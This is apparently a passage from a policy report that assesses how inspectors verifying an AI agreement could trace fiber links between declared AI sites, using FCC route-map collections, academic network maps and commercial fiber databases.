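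The FCC had a reasonable answer to requests like this. It thought that no sensible nationwide measure of competition could depend on finer detail than the census-block data, and it offered to consider other formats that didn't add to the security risk. The same data would be less useful to an inspector, because a carrier can have fiber in the census blocks around both sites without having a cable that connects them.

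### What became of the collection

The FCC used the data in April 2017, when it lifted price caps on dedicated lines to customers in counties it judged competitive. A county qualified if at least half of the locations with demand for these lines were within half a mile of a location a competitor served, or if cable companies were present in at least three-quarters of its census blocks. Neither test used the exact path of a cable. For later reviews, the FCC chose to rely on its regular broadband reports instead of collecting the maps again.

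The completeness of the returns is harder to judge. The FCC planned to compare them with the list of companies that had filed Form 477, its regular broadband report, and to treat any company missing from the new collection as probably having relevant data. The FCC could identify companies that filed nothing this way, but not routes missing from a company's map. It also said it didn't intend to penalize companies that made reasonable efforts to identify their routes, which was fair to small carriers but made omissions less risky.

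### A precedent for inspectors

The collection is good evidence that a regulator can compel route maps from a large and reluctant industry. The FCC imposed a common format despite objections about cost, and backed its order with fines. Its confidentiality rules let outsiders use some of the data without publishing it. Adding a strand count to each line would have been a small change to the format, but it might have been a lot of work for carriers with poor records.

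The FCC had authority over these companies because they provided communications services. Some owners of private networks had to respond too, but an AI company that built a cable only for its own use might not be covered by a similar order. A government that joined an agreement on AI sites would probably need a new law that covers fiber users as well as carriers.

A collection like the FCC's would also be too slow for an inspector, who would need updates whenever a carrier connected new strands to a declared site, or at least several times a year. The FCC ordered its collection in December 2012 and received the last scheduled returns 26 months later. Carriers then had no duty to update their maps, so a cable built in March 2015 would never have appeared. Some other countries have standing mapping rules that do require updates.

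Secrecy may be the hardest part to copy. The FCC withheld exact routes even from American lawyers who had signed confidentiality agreements, and the US government would probably be more reluctant to show them to foreign inspectors. The FCC did tell reviewers how far a building was from fiber without showing them the route. As a possible compromise, a national regulator could similarly keep the full map and tell inspectors only whether one user holds more than an agreed number of strands between two declared sites. The inspectors would have to trust the regulator's answer, which is difficult if they suspect its government of helping to hide the link.

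## Researchers rebuild the long-haul map, 2011 to 2026

While the FCC was collecting route maps and keeping them confidential, four computer scientists were building their own from documents that anyone could download. They concentrated on long-haul routes, which carriers could leave off the FCC's maps. *InterTubes* (Durairajan, Barford and colleagues, 2015) describes their method. The work took four years, according to Route Fifty's *Internet map shines a light on capacity and security*.

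### Four steps

The researchers counted a link as long-haul if it ran at least 30 miles, connected population centers of at least 100,000 people, or had at least two internet providers sharing it. Meeting one condition was enough, so a short link between small towns could qualify if two providers used it. The researchers settled on these numbers gradually as they refined the map, which they built in four steps:

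1. They took the published maps of nine providers, including AT&T, Comcast, Level 3 and Verizon, that gave the actual course of each cable. These maps supplied 267 cities, 1,258 links and 512 conduits.
2. They checked these routes against public records and looked for places where several providers followed the same path.
3. They added eleven providers, including Sprint, CenturyLink and Cox, whose maps named the cities at each end of a link but not the route between them. They drew each of these links provisionally along the nearest known right of way, such as a road or railway.
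4. They searched public records again to confirm or correct the provisional routes.

Some of the nine detailed maps were years old. The researchers used them anyway because companies rarely stop using old conduits and often pull new cables through them.

Many of the records the researchers used for checking had little to do with mapping the internet. For Comcast, they used plans for a highway near Orlando that listed the utilities along its path, a cable franchise agreement from Fairfax County, Virginia, and photographs from a city council update in Urbana, Illinois. In the fourth step, they sometimes identified a route by elimination. Only a few rights of way join most pairs of cities, so ruling out one or two could be enough.

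The finished map has 273 cities, 2,411 links and 542 conduits. Each link belongs to one provider, so the average conduit carries links from about 4.4 of the 20 providers. When several providers' lines followed the same right of way, the researchers inferred that the cables lay in the same bundle or in neighboring pipes and counted them as one conduit, so a conduit on the map can include more than one pipe.

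About 90% of the conduits had at least two of the 20 providers, and 53.5% had at least four. Nineteen providers shared the routes from Phoenix to Tucson, from Salt Lake City to Denver, and from Philadelphia to New York. The eleven providers added in the third step used 347 conduits, of which only 30 were new to the map. The method may have exaggerated this overlap a little, because a line drawn along the nearest main road often lands on a route that another provider already uses.

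In other places the map shows too few providers. The researchers compared it with 4.9 million traceroutes from early 2014. A traceroute lists the routers that data passes through, and the routers' names often indicate their owner and city. The researchers had found 18 providers between Portland and Seattle in their documents, and the traceroutes suggested 13 more.

### Finding shared routes with a web search

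Sprint's map showed the cities on its network but not the routes of its cables. To find the route from Los Angeles to San Francisco, Durairajan and colleagues searched the web for "los angeles to san francisco fiber iru at&t sprint" and found a document on the US Tax Court's website about a conduit along the "coastal route". Qwest had started building the conduit, and Sprint, AT&T, MCI and WilTel had bought or leased parts of it and pulled their own cables through.

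After a decade of mergers, Qwest belonged to CenturyLink, MCI to Verizon and WilTel to Level 3. The document therefore showed five of the 20 providers on the route. It also showed CenturyLink and Verizon together on several other routes, including Houston to Dallas and Denver to El Paso. The file's name contains "anschutz", the surname of Qwest's founder, so the information about this conduit is probably public only because of a tax dispute.

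The second example is a much shorter link in Florida. Cox's map showed a link between Gainesville and Ocala but not its route. The researchers searched for "level 3 and cox fiber iru ocala" and found a lease agreement on a City of Ocala website, which indicated that Cox used Level 3's fiber between the two cities. Level 3 was one of the nine providers with a detailed map, so the researchers now had Cox's exact route. They repeated the search with other providers' names and found a news article saying that Comcast used 19,000 miles of Level 3's fiber. The article's map highlighted the Ocala to Gainesville route, so they inferred that Comcast was in the conduit too.

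The researchers recorded Level 3, Cox and Comcast as sharing the conduit. The evidence is strongest for Level 3, which had published its own route, and good for Cox, which appears in a lease. For Comcast, the only evidence is a highlighted line on a national map. The researchers didn't record how many strands each company held or when its rights would end.

Lawsuits were another source. Landowners sued Sprint, Qwest, Level 3 and WilTel for installing cables on their land along railways, and a public website about the settlements describes where this happened.

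These searches show that private fiber deals can leave public traces, sometimes in places where no telecom regulator would look. They don't show how often deals leave such traces, because the researchers chose two successful examples to illustrate their method and don't report how many searches found nothing.

### Gaps in the map

The researchers say the map "is not complete", even though they went through hundreds of documents. They considered it good enough for questions that don't depend on local detail within cities. They also compared it by eye with commercial route maps and found that they agreed, but couldn't tell where the vendors got their data.

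David Wetherall, a computer scientist at Google and the University of Washington, was more critical in a published review. He called the map "not convincing as an assessment of risks due to shared physical infrastructure", according to Route Fifty. He pointed out that it left out wireless and satellite links, and thought it was hard to judge risk without combining the map with other kinds of data. He disputed the conclusions about risk but not the conduit routes. His objection also applies to an inspector, who can learn little from a conduit's route about what anyone uses it for.

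Network operators had a different complaint. In *Academic Paper*, a discussion on an operators' mailing list, Beck (2015) defended the researchers, arguing that the industry "classifies virtually everything as proprietary". Beck, who sold network capacity, asked whether anyone knew of a better paper. One operator suggested a 2006 industry report whose writers had seen carriers' private maps and had staff to check routes on the ground. He summarized its findings as "Circuit route diversity sucks", meaning that customers who paid for two separate routes often didn't have them.

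The most specific criticism came three years later, in *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* (Bozkurt, Aqeel and colleagues, 2018). Bozkurt and colleagues obtained the length of each conduit from the InterTubes researchers. (They count 540 conduits, not 542.) The paths of 31 conduits, about 6%, were unknown, so the InterTubes researchers could supply only the straight-line distance between the two ends. These 31 are all long, mostly run east to west, and make up 33% of the map's total length.

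Even 33% is too low, because cables don't run in straight lines. The typical conduit on the map is 20% longer than the straight line between its ends, and if the same is true of these 31, their share rises to about 37%. The long links probably run through shorter segments that are already on the map, which makes the problem less serious. But those segments can be combined in many ways, and nobody outside the carriers knows which combination is right. An inspector tracing a link between AI sites on opposite sides of the country would run into this problem.

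Bozkurt and colleagues also found signs that the map's lists of providers were incomplete. The mapped links of 8 of the 20 providers didn't form a single connected network, though a working national network would have to. AT&T advertised delays between some cities that were too short for its mapped links, so it must have had fiber on other routes, either in conduits missing from the map or in conduits where the map didn't list it.

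The researchers then tested whether data travel times matched the mapped lengths, using the servers of a content delivery network, a company that stores copies of websites in many cities so that pages load faster. Counting each direction separately, 552 of the 1,080 links had servers near both ends. The round-trip time was close to what the conduit's length predicted (within 25% or half a millisecond, whichever was larger) on only 124 links, or 11% of all links and 22% of those they could test.

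Delay is a poor guide to which conduit someone's data uses. The conduit between Phoenix and Salt Lake City, for example, is 944 km long, which should give a round trip of 9.25 milliseconds, but the fastest measured was 15.1 milliseconds. The traceroute showed routers near both ends and no routers between them, so the data had probably taken a longer path that the traceroute couldn't show. In a few cases, carriers add spools of fiber to slow a link down so that they can sell faster and slower grades of service.

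### City networks and inferred routes

Two later projects extended the work to fiber within cities and to the rest of the world. *Characteristics of Metro Fiber Deployments in the US* (2020), by Mani, Nance Hall and colleagues, covers the first. The researchers searched Google for phrases such as "metro fiber maps" and collected maps of 204 networks from 72 providers. Where a provider offered only a picture, they traced it by hand. The resulting dataset covers 368 of the 381 metropolitan areas in the lower 48 states and about 505,000 miles.

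Those are route miles. The researchers say they write "fiber" for convenience, but each line is a conduit with many strands inside. They also say they can't show how complete the maps are, because no objective record of all metro fiber exists for comparison. The city totals suggest that coverage is uneven. Philadelphia has 21,895 miles and Boston only 2,046, although Philadelphia's metropolitan area has just 27% more people. Some of that gap may be real, but some probably reflects which companies put good maps online.

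Mani and colleagues found that metro fiber almost always follows roads, which narrows the search around a known building. Some providers, however, listed only the city of a data center or network site, not its address, so the researchers had to leave those sites out of their distance measurements.

The second project is the Internet Geographic Database, or iGDB, which Anderson, Salamatian and colleagues (*iGDB*, 2022) built to connect physical maps with data about how traffic moves. Its 8,323 land routes around the world are all guesses. The researchers used an older collection of provider maps to identify which pairs of cities were connected, then drew the shortest route by road between each pair. They left out the exact cable paths because they considered them too sensitive to publish.

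iGDB's developers compared its U.S. routes with a copy of the InterTubes map and found that most of the older map's routes had an iGDB route within 25 miles. That is close enough for studying delays across a continent but not for finding a trench. Because they had considered only roads, their method missed a route from Atlanta to Houston that probably follows a gas pipeline. It also produced many routes that weren't on the InterTubes map, and they couldn't confirm whether those had any fiber.

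Anderson and colleagues also report that fewer providers now publish exact maps. If so, someone starting the InterTubes project today would have fewer exact maps for the first step and would have to infer more of the routes. Inferred lines can look as convincing as surveyed ones. *Robustness Analysis of Australia's Internet Using a Multilayer Network Model* (2026) gives a Queensland example: several providers' maps show a link between Rockhampton and Mount Isa, but the real cables probably run through Longreach or Hughenden.

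Guo and Su (2025), in *The effect of the network in cutting carbon for geo-shifted workloads*, used iGDB for a task close to an inspector's. They wanted to find the routes data takes between the data center regions of Amazon and Google so they could estimate the carbon emissions along the way. Many of these regions weren't near a major network hub, so Guo and Su had to connect them to the nearest fiber by hand. They also ran traceroutes between Google's own regions, and none showed any intermediate stops.

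That left them without evidence of the local connection at each end of a cloud company's link or the path between, the two things an inspector would most want to know. They assumed that data follows the shortest path between hubs, which was reasonable for estimating average emissions but would be a weak basis for accusing a company of having an undeclared cable.

### Testing what public data can prove

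The studies so far offer little help in deciding how much to trust a particular inference. In *Disjoint in Name Only*, Sahoo and Acharya (2026) address this by asking what public data can establish about the risk when a customer can't see whether two carriers' cables share a trench.

The researchers tested three signals. For each, they fixed a rule for flagging a pair of networks or cables, then measured how often the rule flagged control pairs, which were less likely to share anything. Where they had documented cases of shared damage, they also measured how many the rule caught.

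| Signal | Rule for flagging a pair | Control pairs flagged | Known cases caught | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared buildings | Of all the facilities two operators list, at least 20% are on both lists | 1.5% (15 of 976) | No known cases to test | Accepted |
| Shared coastline | Two undersea cables land in the same zone, 25 km in radius | 10.3% of 2,625 | 10 of 11 | Accepted |
| Simultaneous failures | Both networks withdraw unusually many routes in the same minute | 44.4% of 24,000 random shuffles | 0 of 12 | Rejected |

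The first signal relies on PeeringDB, a public directory in which network operators list the buildings where they connect with others. The strongest match was between SEACOM and Liquid, two operators in Africa that share 14 of the about 33 facilities that either one lists. The low rate among control pairs is encouraging, but without known cases nobody can say how many real overlaps the rule misses. Operators also fill in the directory themselves, some more thoroughly than others.

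The second signal has better support because the researchers could check it against cables damaged together in 2024, although eleven cases is a small sample. It missed only one pair, two Baltic cables that land 357 km apart, too far apart for the rule to flag. The 10.3% probably overestimates false alarms, since some of the control pairs do come ashore at the same hubs, such as Singapore.

When a cable breaks, the networks that depend on it withdraw routes, which means they announce that they can no longer reach certain addresses. These withdrawals came in scattered bursts, though under the third idea two networks on the same cable should have made them at about the same time. More than 23,000 networks made 648,101 withdrawals in a single hour around the Red Sea cable damage.

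The comparison for this signal is a little odd, because if chance alone produced a match 44.4% of the time, about five of the twelve real pairs should have matched by accident. The shuffled data may not resemble the real pairs very closely. Either way, the rule matched none of the real pairs, and Sahoo and Acharya were right to drop it. They suggest testing periods longer than a minute next.

Error rates like these matter a great deal when there are many pairs to check. Forty-five declared sites make 990 pairs, so a test that wrongly flagged 1.5% of them would produce about 15 false alarms, which a small team could investigate. A rate of 10.3% would produce about 102, and 44.4% about 440. The InterTubes inferences have no measured error rate of this kind, so nobody knows which of these cases they resemble.

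Two accepted signals, equipment in the same building and a shared landing zone, don't prove that two carriers share a cable. Operators with equipment in the same building may send a given customer's data through different buildings. A shared landing zone is evidence only about the coast, and neither signal covers the long overland routes between American cities. The absence of a signal doesn't prove that two routes are separate, either.

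For land routes, Sahoo and Acharya propose a test based on delay, which they haven't yet run. Light in fiber travels about 102 km and back in a millisecond, so the fastest round trip between two cities gives an upper limit on the length of the path. If two networks' paths appear almost equally long, they may share a trench, though the researchers acknowledge that separate routes can also have similar lengths. They would accept the test if it flagged no more than 20% of control pairs, which is a generous limit. Bozkurt and colleagues found mismatches between delay and mapped length, which is another reason for caution. The test also needs measuring machines at both ends of a path, so it couldn't be used on private dark fiber between two AI sites unless the owner cooperated.

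### Repeating the search for two declared sites

An inspector wouldn't need four years to apply the InterTubes method to one pair of sites, because only a few rights of way run between them. The inspector would list the roads, railways and pipelines between the sites, use published maps to find which carriers have conduits there, and then search court files, city council papers and permits for each carrier's name together with the towns along the way.

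This method should work fairly well for finding conduits and the large carriers in them. Finding an AI company that leases strands from one of those carriers would be harder. In both worked examples, the researchers already knew from a published map that Sprint or Cox had a link between the two cities, so they included the company's name in the search. Researchers would have no such lead for an AI company that publishes no network map, and the company may sign leases through a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name.

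A document can establish that a company was on a route, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the company wasn't there. The Ocala lease is public because a city put it online, and the coastal conduit appears in a tax court document. A lease between two private companies that never end up in court may leave no public record.

The maps don't show strand counts. *The Revenge of Distance*, a 2003 study of weak points in fiber networks, reports that carriers typically had between 40 and 800 fibers along each route. A line on a map could therefore represent a cable with too few fibers for a large training run or one with plenty, and modern cables have widened the range.

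They also don't reliably identify who holds the strands now. InterTubes cites a 2004 press release about Comcast's rights to Level 3's fiber. If those rights ran for the common 20-year term, they expired in 2024 unless the companies renewed them. Customers on lit circuits may not even know their own routes. Another operator in Beck's mailing list discussion complained that carriers move circuits and send, at most, a cryptic maintenance notice.

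These maps are probably most useful for deciding which carriers to question. A researcher can often work out online that a conduit runs between two cities and that, for example, six carriers are likely to have fiber in it. An inspector with legal powers could then ask those six how many strands they have there and who holds them.

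## Commercial route databases in 2026

Academic researchers had to piece their maps together from whatever carriers and public offices had put online. Several companies do similar work full time and sell the results, and some carriers send them route data directly. Their customers usually want to know which carriers to call about a particular building or plot of land. The products' contents largely reflect that need, since customers can ask about strands when they call.

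### From telecom planners to land developers

GeoTel, founded in central Florida in 2001, sells more than 15 telecom datasets, including fiber routes, cell towers, data centers and buildings with fiber service. Its clients include AT&T, Verizon, Lumen, Cisco and Meta. A carrier can use the route data to see where its competitors have fiber, and a company choosing an office can see which carriers have fiber nearby.

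The US Navy is also a GeoTel customer. BidNet Direct's *COMBINED SYNOPSIS/SOLICITATION #: N0017822Q6736* reproduces a notice of the Naval Surface Warfare Center's plan to buy GeoTel's metro and long-haul route data without competitive bidding. In July 2024, the center announced a similar plan to renew its GeoTel subscription, according to SAM Daily (2024).

FiberLocator is a competing product that in 2022 belonged to CCMI, a publisher of telecom data. International Telecoms Week's *FIBERLOCATOR* says its purpose is to help users find out which carriers they can contact in an area. At first, customers' software could retrieve FiberLocator's routes only as map images. In 2022 FiberLocator began supplying the lines themselves, but only for a small area around a chosen point, presumably to stop anyone from copying the whole database.

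More recently, companies that map land and power lines have added fiber, because a data center needs all three. LandGate, which sells land and energy data, added fiber routes and data centers in May 2024 (Beeson, 2024, *LandGate's site analysis platform adds fiber and data center information*). Transect, whose software helps developers choose sites, sells a fiber layer as an add-on. PVcase, which makes software for solar developers, includes a fiber layer in two of its three plans.

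FiberLocator (2026) announced a new platform in May and planned to release it publicly in July. The platform was to have several price tiers, more options for downloading data, and new tools for carriers that publish their routes on it. Data Center Post listed carriers, corporate network planners, infrastructure developers and investors among the intended users.

Some products described as fiber maps don't show cables. id.land's *Fiber Availability Overlay*, for example, uses federal data to fill a map with hexagons, each listing the carriers that offer service there and their advertised speeds. The overlay is useful for choosing a factory site, but it can't be used to trace a cable route.

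### How lines get onto the map

GeoTel's *What Are Fiber Maps?* describes how the company builds its maps. Staff collect information from carriers, permits, field research and regulatory filings. Those filings can't include the FCC's confidential route maps. Staff then check the information, convert it to a standard format, and draw each route along the streets and corridors it follows. GeoTel also invites companies that own fiber networks or data centers to upload their own maps.

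The accuracy of a mapped line depends on its source. A carrier's engineering file may place a cable within a few meters, while a line traced from a sales brochure may be on the wrong side of town. GeoTel's *Carrier Fiber Maps and Fiber Route Data by Carrier* says that every route includes the operating carrier's name and the route miles, but doesn't mention a field for the source. Customers may therefore have trouble telling which lines came from engineering files and which were traced from brochures.

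FiberLocator says it gets its data directly from providers. LandGate's *Fiber Optics*, a listing in a catalog run by the mapping-software company Esri, describes a mix of public and private sources that LandGate checks against each other.

The source of Transect's route data is less clear. Transect's *Fiber Optic & Data Center Info* says that carriers provide the data, but also that users can't export it because of Transect's agreement with "the data provider". This suggests that another company collects the routes and licenses them to Transect.

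The same company may supply other products. PVcase's *Pricing plans for every stage of project development* lists the owner, operator, route type, status, and lit or dark service for each fiber route, and Transect has the same five fields. This could be a coincidence, since these are obvious things to record. But if the two products share a supplier, finding the same cable in both would count as only one piece of evidence.

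### Four products compared

The table compares the four products. Its information comes from the vendors' own descriptions, except for FiberLocator's carrier count and GeoTel's price. "Not stated" means the vendor's product descriptions and announcements include no figure.

| | GeoTel | FiberLocator | Transect | LandGate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claimed mileage | 5.2 million or 5.7 million | Not stated | About 500,000 | More than 1.8 million |
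| Number of carriers | Over 1,000 or over 7,500 | Over 200 (undated) | Not stated | Not stated |
| Origin of data | Carriers, filings, permits, field research | Carriers | Carriers, apparently through another company | Public and private sources |
| Update cycle | Quarterly deliveries in 2025 | Not stated | Every two months, as planned | "Continually" |
| Main fields | Carrier, route miles, cable placement | Carrier, metro or long-haul | Owner, operator, type, status, lit or dark, kind of right | Owner, operator, type, lit or dark, strand count |
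| Export | Yes, with limits on sharing | Yes, with more options for advanced users | No | Yes |
| Price | Up to $116,650 for one government order | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

FiberLocator's carrier count comes from *FiberLocator*, a description by the data center company CyrusOne. The count may be well out of date, since FiberLocator says it has greatly expanded its sources.

HigherGov's *Award to GeoTel Communications, LLC for TeleTracker services* (2024) records a Marine Corps order, placed in May 2024, for licenses to TeleTracker, GeoTel's map for people without specialist software. The order could originally run until April 2029, but this was later shortened to April 2028. Its maximum price works out at about $23,000 a year over five years or $29,000 over four. The number of licenses is unclear, so these figures are a poor guide to what one user pays.

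Customers who need data on only one location can spend less. GeoTel's *Fiber Maps for Telecommunications Geospatial Intelligence* offers a report on one address without an annual license, usually within the same business day. FiberLocator has offered a similar map of a single location.

GeoTel lets customers share licensed data with third parties within the terms of their agreement. An inspector would need to check those terms before passing the routes to colleagues from several countries. With Transect, the inspector would have to read lines off the screen one at a time, and the fiber data doesn't appear in Transect's printed reports.

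### Why the mileages differ

GeoTel claims about ten times as many miles as Transect. Neither company is necessarily wrong, because "miles of fiber" can mean several things.

GeoTel's national total must refer to route miles rather than fiber miles, because Zayo alone reports 15 million fiber miles, nearly three times that total. It is unclear how many times GeoTel counts each route.

If five carriers have cables in the same 100-mile conduit, a database that draws one line for each carrier has 500 miles of routes, while one that draws the conduit once has 100. GeoTel names a carrier for every route, so it probably counts each carrier's line separately. On the InterTubes map of long-haul routes, the average conduit held links from about 4.4 providers. If that average applied to all of GeoTel's data, its 5.2 million miles would correspond to about 1.2 million miles of conduit. Sharing is probably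 less common on small local networks, so the actual conduit mileage may be higher.

Separate counting doesn't explain the whole gap with Transect, however, because Transect's lines have owners too. If Transect also draws a line for each carrier, it must cover fewer carriers or less of each network. Zayo reports 133,000 route miles and Uniti about 240,000. Those two companies alone would account for about three-quarters of Transect's total, leaving only 127,000 miles for AT&T, Verizon, Lumen and everyone else. (Some of the two companies' miles may overlap.)

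Metro fiber probably makes up much of the difference. GeoTel's *Carrier Fiber Routes* covers metro, middle-mile (between local networks and the main backbone) and long-haul fiber in cities and rural areas. Mani and colleagues mapped American city networks and found about 505,000 miles of metro routes from just 72 providers. That is roughly as much as Transect has for all types of fiber, so although Transect includes metro lines, it can't have all of them.

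Laterals account for only a small part of the 4.7-million-mile gap. GeoTel's maps include them, and the company lists more than 15 million buildings. If every building had its own 100-foot lateral, the total would be about 284,000 miles. Many of the buildings are only near fiber and have no lateral yet.

#### Disagreements within the vendors' own figures

GeoTel's numbers also vary across its website. Its company profile lists 5.2 million route miles and more than 1,000 carriers, while its guide to fiber maps lists 5.7 million miles and more than 7,500 carriers. The guide's figures are probably newer, because it credits the company with over 25 years of experience, compared with 23 elsewhere.

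Growth alone could explain the extra miles, but the carrier count is harder to explain. If GeoTel added 6,500 carriers and 500,000 miles, each new carrier added only 77 miles on average. Small local networks could be that short, and the FCC once estimated that about 6,400 companies would have to answer its questions about dedicated lines. GeoTel may also have started counting every carrier in its data, including those listed only as serving a building.

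LandGate's total has grown much faster. It was 800,000 route miles in May 2024, and LandGate's president, Kaiser, put it at over 1.2 million in January 2026 in *Data Centers and Fiber Networks*. By October, LandGate was advertising more than 1.8 million. That is an increase of about 600,000 miles in nine months, more than four times the size of Zayo's network. Carriers can't have built that much that fast, so most of it must be existing fiber that LandGate has newly obtained data on or counted differently.

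Mileage totals are a poor way to choose between products, because a larger total may mean more routes, more carriers on the same routes, or more local lines unrelated to AI sites. It would be more useful to ask a vendor for every line within a mile of the two sites and see which carriers are missing.

### What Transect records about a line

Transect publishes the fullest list of fields of the four. Several of these fields relate to who controls a cable, which the academic maps couldn't reliably show.

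| Field | What it can contain | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | Usually a short form of the owner's name | Which of the owner's cables this is, since names aren't unique |
| Type | Long-haul, regional or metro backbone, or metro last mile | Whether the line connects to the next one |
| Service type | Lit, dark or a mix | How many strands are dark |
| Status | Operational, abandoned, under development or idle | When the status changed |
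| Operator and owner | The current company in each role, which may be the same | Customers that use some of the strands |
| Previous owner | The company that owned the line before | The date of the sale |
| Kind of right | Owned, leased or held under an IRU | When a lease or IRU ends |
| Placement | Overhead or underground | Whether other cables share the poles or conduit |
| Length | Miles | Strand count |

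The kind of right is the most unusual of these fields, since even the FCC's route maps didn't distinguish owned fiber from fiber held under IRUs. If Zayo supplied full details of its partly leased route from Oregon to Nevada, for example, a Transect user could see where the leased part began and who owned it.

But the field describes a whole line, even though rights apply to individual strands. Suppose again that a carrier leases 200 strands of its 864-strand cable to an AI company. The line could correctly be labeled "owned", or "mix" if some strands are lit, but an inspector wouldn't learn about the AI company from either label. A second carrier with an IRU in the cable might have its own line marked "IRU", since it sells service over its strands. The AI company probably wouldn't have its own line, because Transect gets its data from the companies that operate lines, and a customer has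 no need to send any.

After a merger, the previous-owner field could connect the old company name in a permit or court record to a current company. InterTubes had to trace mergers independently. The field holds only one earlier owner, so a cable that changed hands three times would still need some research.

A line's status could be more important for finding new links. A line marked "under development" between two declared sites would alert an inspector before anyone could use the cable. Transect plans to update the data every two months but warns of delays, so the inspector might not see the listing until the cable was in service.

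Transect also cautions that any field may be blank for some lines, but doesn't say for what proportion. If a user filters the map for dark fiber, a dark line whose service type is blank may not appear in the results. An inspector should therefore look at every line near a site before applying any filter.

Transect users can filter lines by placement, operator, owner, service type, status and type. They can't filter by the kind of right, so they can't search for all the lines held under IRUs in a state. Transect doesn't allow exports, so users can't search the data in other software either.

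### Does LandGate have strand counts?

Neither Transect nor PVcase lists strand count, but LandGate's *Fiber Network Data & Analysis* advertises "data on fiber type, strand count, and conduit capacity". If these data were available for most lines, LandGate would fill the largest gap in the other products.

LandGate doesn't say what share of its lines have strand counts, how it gets the counts, or how old they are. A company could truthfully advertise strand counts even if it had them for only 2% of its lines. LandGate's *Dark Fiber & Data Center Site Selection* (2025), which introduced its dark fiber layer, says users can filter locations by fiber density, ownership and distance from internet exchange points. It doesn't mention filtering by strand count, though that feature would be an obvious selling point for AI developers if the data were reasonably complete.

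In the same advertisement, LandGate invites customers to identify "key enterprise, carrier, and hyperscale tenants" and analyze their contracts. (Hyperscale companies are the largest cloud companies.) That information would be very useful to an inspector, but LandGate doesn't list a tenant field or show an example, and it's unclear whether the tenants use a fiber network or a data center. A buyer should ask for a sample before believing either claim, preferably for a route where the buyer already knows the strand count and some of the tenants.

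Even a genuine strand count would cover the whole cable, not one user's share, so an inspector could use it mainly to rule out routes with too few strands.

LandGate's account of dark fiber also needs care. Kaiser writes that many dark fiber routes aren't publicly documented and presents LandGate's nationwide maps as the solution. Yet LandGate's *Identifying Unlisted Fiber Optic Routes to Unlock Premium, Cost-Effective Locations* describes a much less direct way to find such routes:

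1. The developer looks for land close to high-voltage power lines, because utilities often have fiber alongside them.
2. The developer checks for other signs, such as nearby buildings that already have fiber service.
3. Surveyors confirm that a cable exists and is continuous before the developer commits to an IRU. They can look for it underground or use distributed acoustic sensing, which detects vibrations along a fiber.

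The first two steps estimate where fiber is likely to be, and only the third confirms that it's there. A developer looking for a bargain can sensibly work this way, because a wrong guess loses only the cost of a survey. An inspector could use the same clues to decide where to look, but shouldn't treat a power line near two AI sites as evidence of a link.

### Strand counts in North Carolina

Some network owners keep a count for each cable. North Carolina's transport department, NCDOT, has hundreds of miles of fiber connecting traffic signals, signs and other roadside equipment. NCDOT's *NC Fiber Asset Management System* (2022) describes the format of the department's records in detail.

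Each cable has a number, an owner, a managing organization, an installation date and a total fiber count, chosen from a fixed list of 20 values between 2 and 432. Other fields record whether the cable is existing, under construction, planned or proposed, and whether it serves as a main line, a branch, or a connection to a device. The system also stores who last edited each record and when, which an inspector could use to spot records changed shortly before a visit.

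The cable number links each cable to a separate "Allocation" table, which can have many entries per cable. The documentation for the cable records doesn't explain the table's contents, but its name suggests it shows how NCDOT has assigned the fibers. If so, the table is close to what an inspector would need to find out who uses which strands.

NCDOT needs these details because it maintains the cables. A technician repairing a break has to know how many fibers to join, and a planner adding traffic cameras has to know whether any are free. Commercial carriers have the same needs, so they probably keep similar records for most of their newer cables, even though commercial databases don't include strand counts.

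The documentation describes a template with no cables in it, so it doesn't show how often staff fill in the count. The possible values for owner include "Unknown", which suggests some gaps. They also include AT&T, Verizon, Zayo and Duke Energy, although according to the summary NCDOT owns everything in the system. The list may allow for partners' cables, or it may be broader than the department needs.

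The list of strand counts would also need larger values for AI. The Fiber Broadband Association's *The Underappreciated Need to Enable AI and Data Center Growth* (2025) reports that new routes between data centers often have several cables of 864 or 1,728 strands each, both above NCDOT's maximum. Adding these sizes would be a minor change, but anyone entering such a cable today would have to record the wrong count or none.

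NCDOT doesn't publish the records themselves. Under its rules, all the data is "strictly confidential" to the department and its approved contractors, and nobody may release any of it without written approval. Utah's transport department, UDOT, publishes a fiber map layer openly online, last updated in November 2025, with a warning to verify it in the field before using it on a project. The two states evidently disagree about how dangerous such a map is, as officials and researchers did over Sean Gorman's dissertation.

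### Which networks have a reason to publish

Carriers give their routes to vendors because it brings in customers. A developer who sees a carrier's route beside a plot of land may ask that carrier for a quote, and a carrier missing from the map may never hear about the project. Many carriers publish their own maps for the same reason. Lightpath's *Network Overview* has an interactive map of its routes and connected buildings in 11 metro markets, with an address search. The company advertises more than 12,100 route miles and 190 connected data centers.

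A cloud company that builds a cable for its own use has no capacity to sell on it, so it does not need to publish the route to attract customers. Publishing would show competitors where the company is expanding, and might help someone who wanted to cut the cable. Meta is on GeoTel's client list, so it can look up carriers' routes, but GeoTel's description of its service mentions no requirement that customers supply their own.

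LandGate says that standard databases also typically omit unlisted dark fiber owned by utilities, transit authorities and older municipal networks. Some of these owners lease fiber to others, but it's a sideline and they have less reason to advertise than a carrier does. Two AI sites near the same high-voltage line could therefore have a suitable link between them that wouldn't appear on any carrier's map.

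These incentives affect different kinds of link in different ways:

- If an AI company leases strands from a carrier, the carrier's route is likely to be on the map, but without the AI company's name.
- If it builds a private lateral to a carrier's main route, the main route is likely to be there and the lateral may be missing.
- If it builds the whole cable itself, the entire link may be missing unless a vendor finds it through permits or field research.

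GeoTel's use of permits could help with the last two, because a company that declines to send in a map usually still needs permission to dig along a public road. GeoTel doesn't say how many of its lines come from permits or whether it specifically looks for private networks. Its customers mostly want fiber they can buy, so a cable that isn't for sale may not be worth researching.

Carriers also have some reason to overstate their networks. A carrier that rents capacity on someone else's cable can offer service along that route and may draw it as part of its own network. On Telecom Ramblings, an industry site that collects links to carriers' maps, a reader asked in a comment whether the maps show cables the carrier owns, IRUs, or capacity it buys from others. If a database shows all three the same way, a route with one cable can look as if it has several. An inspector would then have more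 carriers to question than necessary, which wastes time but is less serious than missing a link.

### The lack of independent accuracy tests

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of any of these four products. Transect says its lines are typically within a few meters of the real cable, but tells users to confirm the precise location with the carrier. GeoTel claims street-level precision, and says customers typically ask the carrier about exact availability and speeds.

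A claim of accuracy to within a few meters covers only the lines on the map, and the database could still miss half the cables in a city. Completeness matters more to an inspector, who can still identify the right carrier when a cable is drawn on the wrong side of a road but not when it is missing. Transect asks users to report missing lines, but none of the vendors publishes an estimate of how many there are.

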